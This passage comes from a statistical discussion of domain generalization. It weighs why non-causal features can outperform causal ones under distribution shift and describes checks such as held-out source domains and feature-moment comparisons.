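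Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, make a similar point with a simulation. The outcome is $y=ax+s\,b^\top r+\varepsilon$, where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ holds the features they call non-causal, and $s$ is 1 in the source. Using all the features is better than using $x$ alone if $s$ stays at 1, and worse if $s$ changes to $-1$. When $r$ has mean zero and is independent of $x$, dropping $r$ helps only if $s$ falls below $1/2$. Salaudeen (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, likewise finds that causal features can do better on a benchmark only if the other correlations reverse or weaken enough in the new domain.

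Unmeasured causes would favour the larger feature sets for a different reason. Suppose $Y=X_1+W+\varepsilon$, where $W$ is unmeasured but the feature $P=W+\eta$ is available, and $X_1$, $W$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent with variance 1. If the mean of $W$ rises by $t$ in the target, the causal coefficient on $X_1$ alone gives a risk of $2+t^2$. Adding $P$ with its source coefficient of $1/2$ gives $1.5+t^2/4$. The non-causal feature becomes more valuable as the shift grows, the opposite of what happens in account B.

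Reddy and colleagues favour this explanation and support it with estimates of how much the domains differ. But their estimates of the change in the outcome's distribution given the features can't be right. They report mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, of about 2 for seven of the eight datasets, but mutual information with a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 1 bit. By the chain rule for mutual information, their other three estimates for the food-stamp data imply a value of 0.048 instead of the reported 2.118. Across the eight datasets, the implied values range from 0.02 to 0.42. The relationship between the features and the outcome may therefore have changed very little in some datasets, which also fits the mild-shift explanation.

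Wrongly labelled features are a third possibility. In three datasets with large gaps between the feature sets, Machlanski and colleagues find that many features labelled causal or arguably causal have the least stable relation to the outcome, while for many other features the relation hardly changes. They suspect labelling errors or unmeasured confounders. For income, these unstable features include place of birth and race. A person's income can't affect either, which rules out reversed causation for those two features. Confounders or effects that differ between domains seem more likely.

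Nastl and Hardt also checked for errors in labelling features as causal by removing single features from the causal set, adding single features to the arguably causal set and trying 500 random subsets per task. A smaller set clearly beat the full set of features in only one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. The random subsets that did better there all left out the skill that the question tests, which is almost certainly a cause of the outcome. A single labelling mistake is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but 500 subsets are too few to rule out several mistakes at once when there are dozens of features.

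Some effects of the outcome may be both informative and stable. Nastl and Hardt identified such effects in five tasks. These effects alone predicted no better than a constant in the original domain, but adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks. In the skin cancer example of Kostin and colleagues, a model can use a symptom that doesn't shift along with the causes and remain invariant. If the outcome's distribution given all the features is the same in every domain, removing any informative feature only reduces accuracy.

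The explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different datasets. The small size of the causal sets probably matters most, because in seven of the 16 tasks, models that used only those sets did little more than predict the more common outcome.

### Checks without target outcomes

An analyst can start by comparing the feature means and covariances between domains. In the running example with 100 cases per domain, the variance of $X_2$ rises from 2 to 5, an increase of about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. These comparisons show which moments a matching method should use. They can also rule out some interventions, for instance when the covariance difference has negative eigenvalues. In the simulation where all 20 features shift, the change in the target means would lie outside the directions that CIRM allows, so the analyst could detect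 the problem.

With several labelled sources, the analyst can hold out one at a time, treat it as the target and then use its outcomes to score each method. Suppose the running example has a second source in which the variance of $X_2$ is 3, produced by the same mechanism as the target's. Fitting each method on the first source and the second source's features gives these risks in the second source:

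| Account | Source OLS | Plug-in | Covariance matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: features cause the outcome | 0.333 | 0.378 | 0.611 |
| B: outcome causes the features | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| C: hidden variable disturbs both | 0.778 | 0.644 | 0.611 |

Under each account, the method with the lowest held-out risk is also the best of the three in the target. This requires a large enough held-out shift. If the variance had risen only to 2.5, the plug-in estimator would have had the lowest held-out risk under account C, although covariance matching is better in the target. The same procedure can choose penalty weights, and it is a harder test than holding out random cases from every source.

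The analyst can also vary the penalty weight and see how much the target predictions change. If $D$ is the mean squared difference between two sets of predictions, the square roots of their target risks differ by at most $\sqrt D$, so the choice hardly matters when $D$ is tiny. In the running example, the predictions of source OLS and covariance matching differ by 0.5 in mean square, half the source variance of the outcome, so the choice could matter a lot. The calculation uses only features, so it gives 0.5 under all three accounts and can't show which predictor is better.

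Holding out source domains can show which account is right only if the target changed in the same way as the sources. Otherwise the result can be misleading, as it was for DRIG-A when a hidden variable disturbed the second instrument only in the target.

Agreement between methods can be just as misleading. Suppose the features are causes of the outcome, and the only change in the target is that the intercept of the outcome equation rises by 5. The feature distribution stays the same, so source OLS, the plug-in estimator and DIP all give the same predictions. These predictions are on average 5 too low, but comparing the methods or the feature distributions wouldn't reveal the error.
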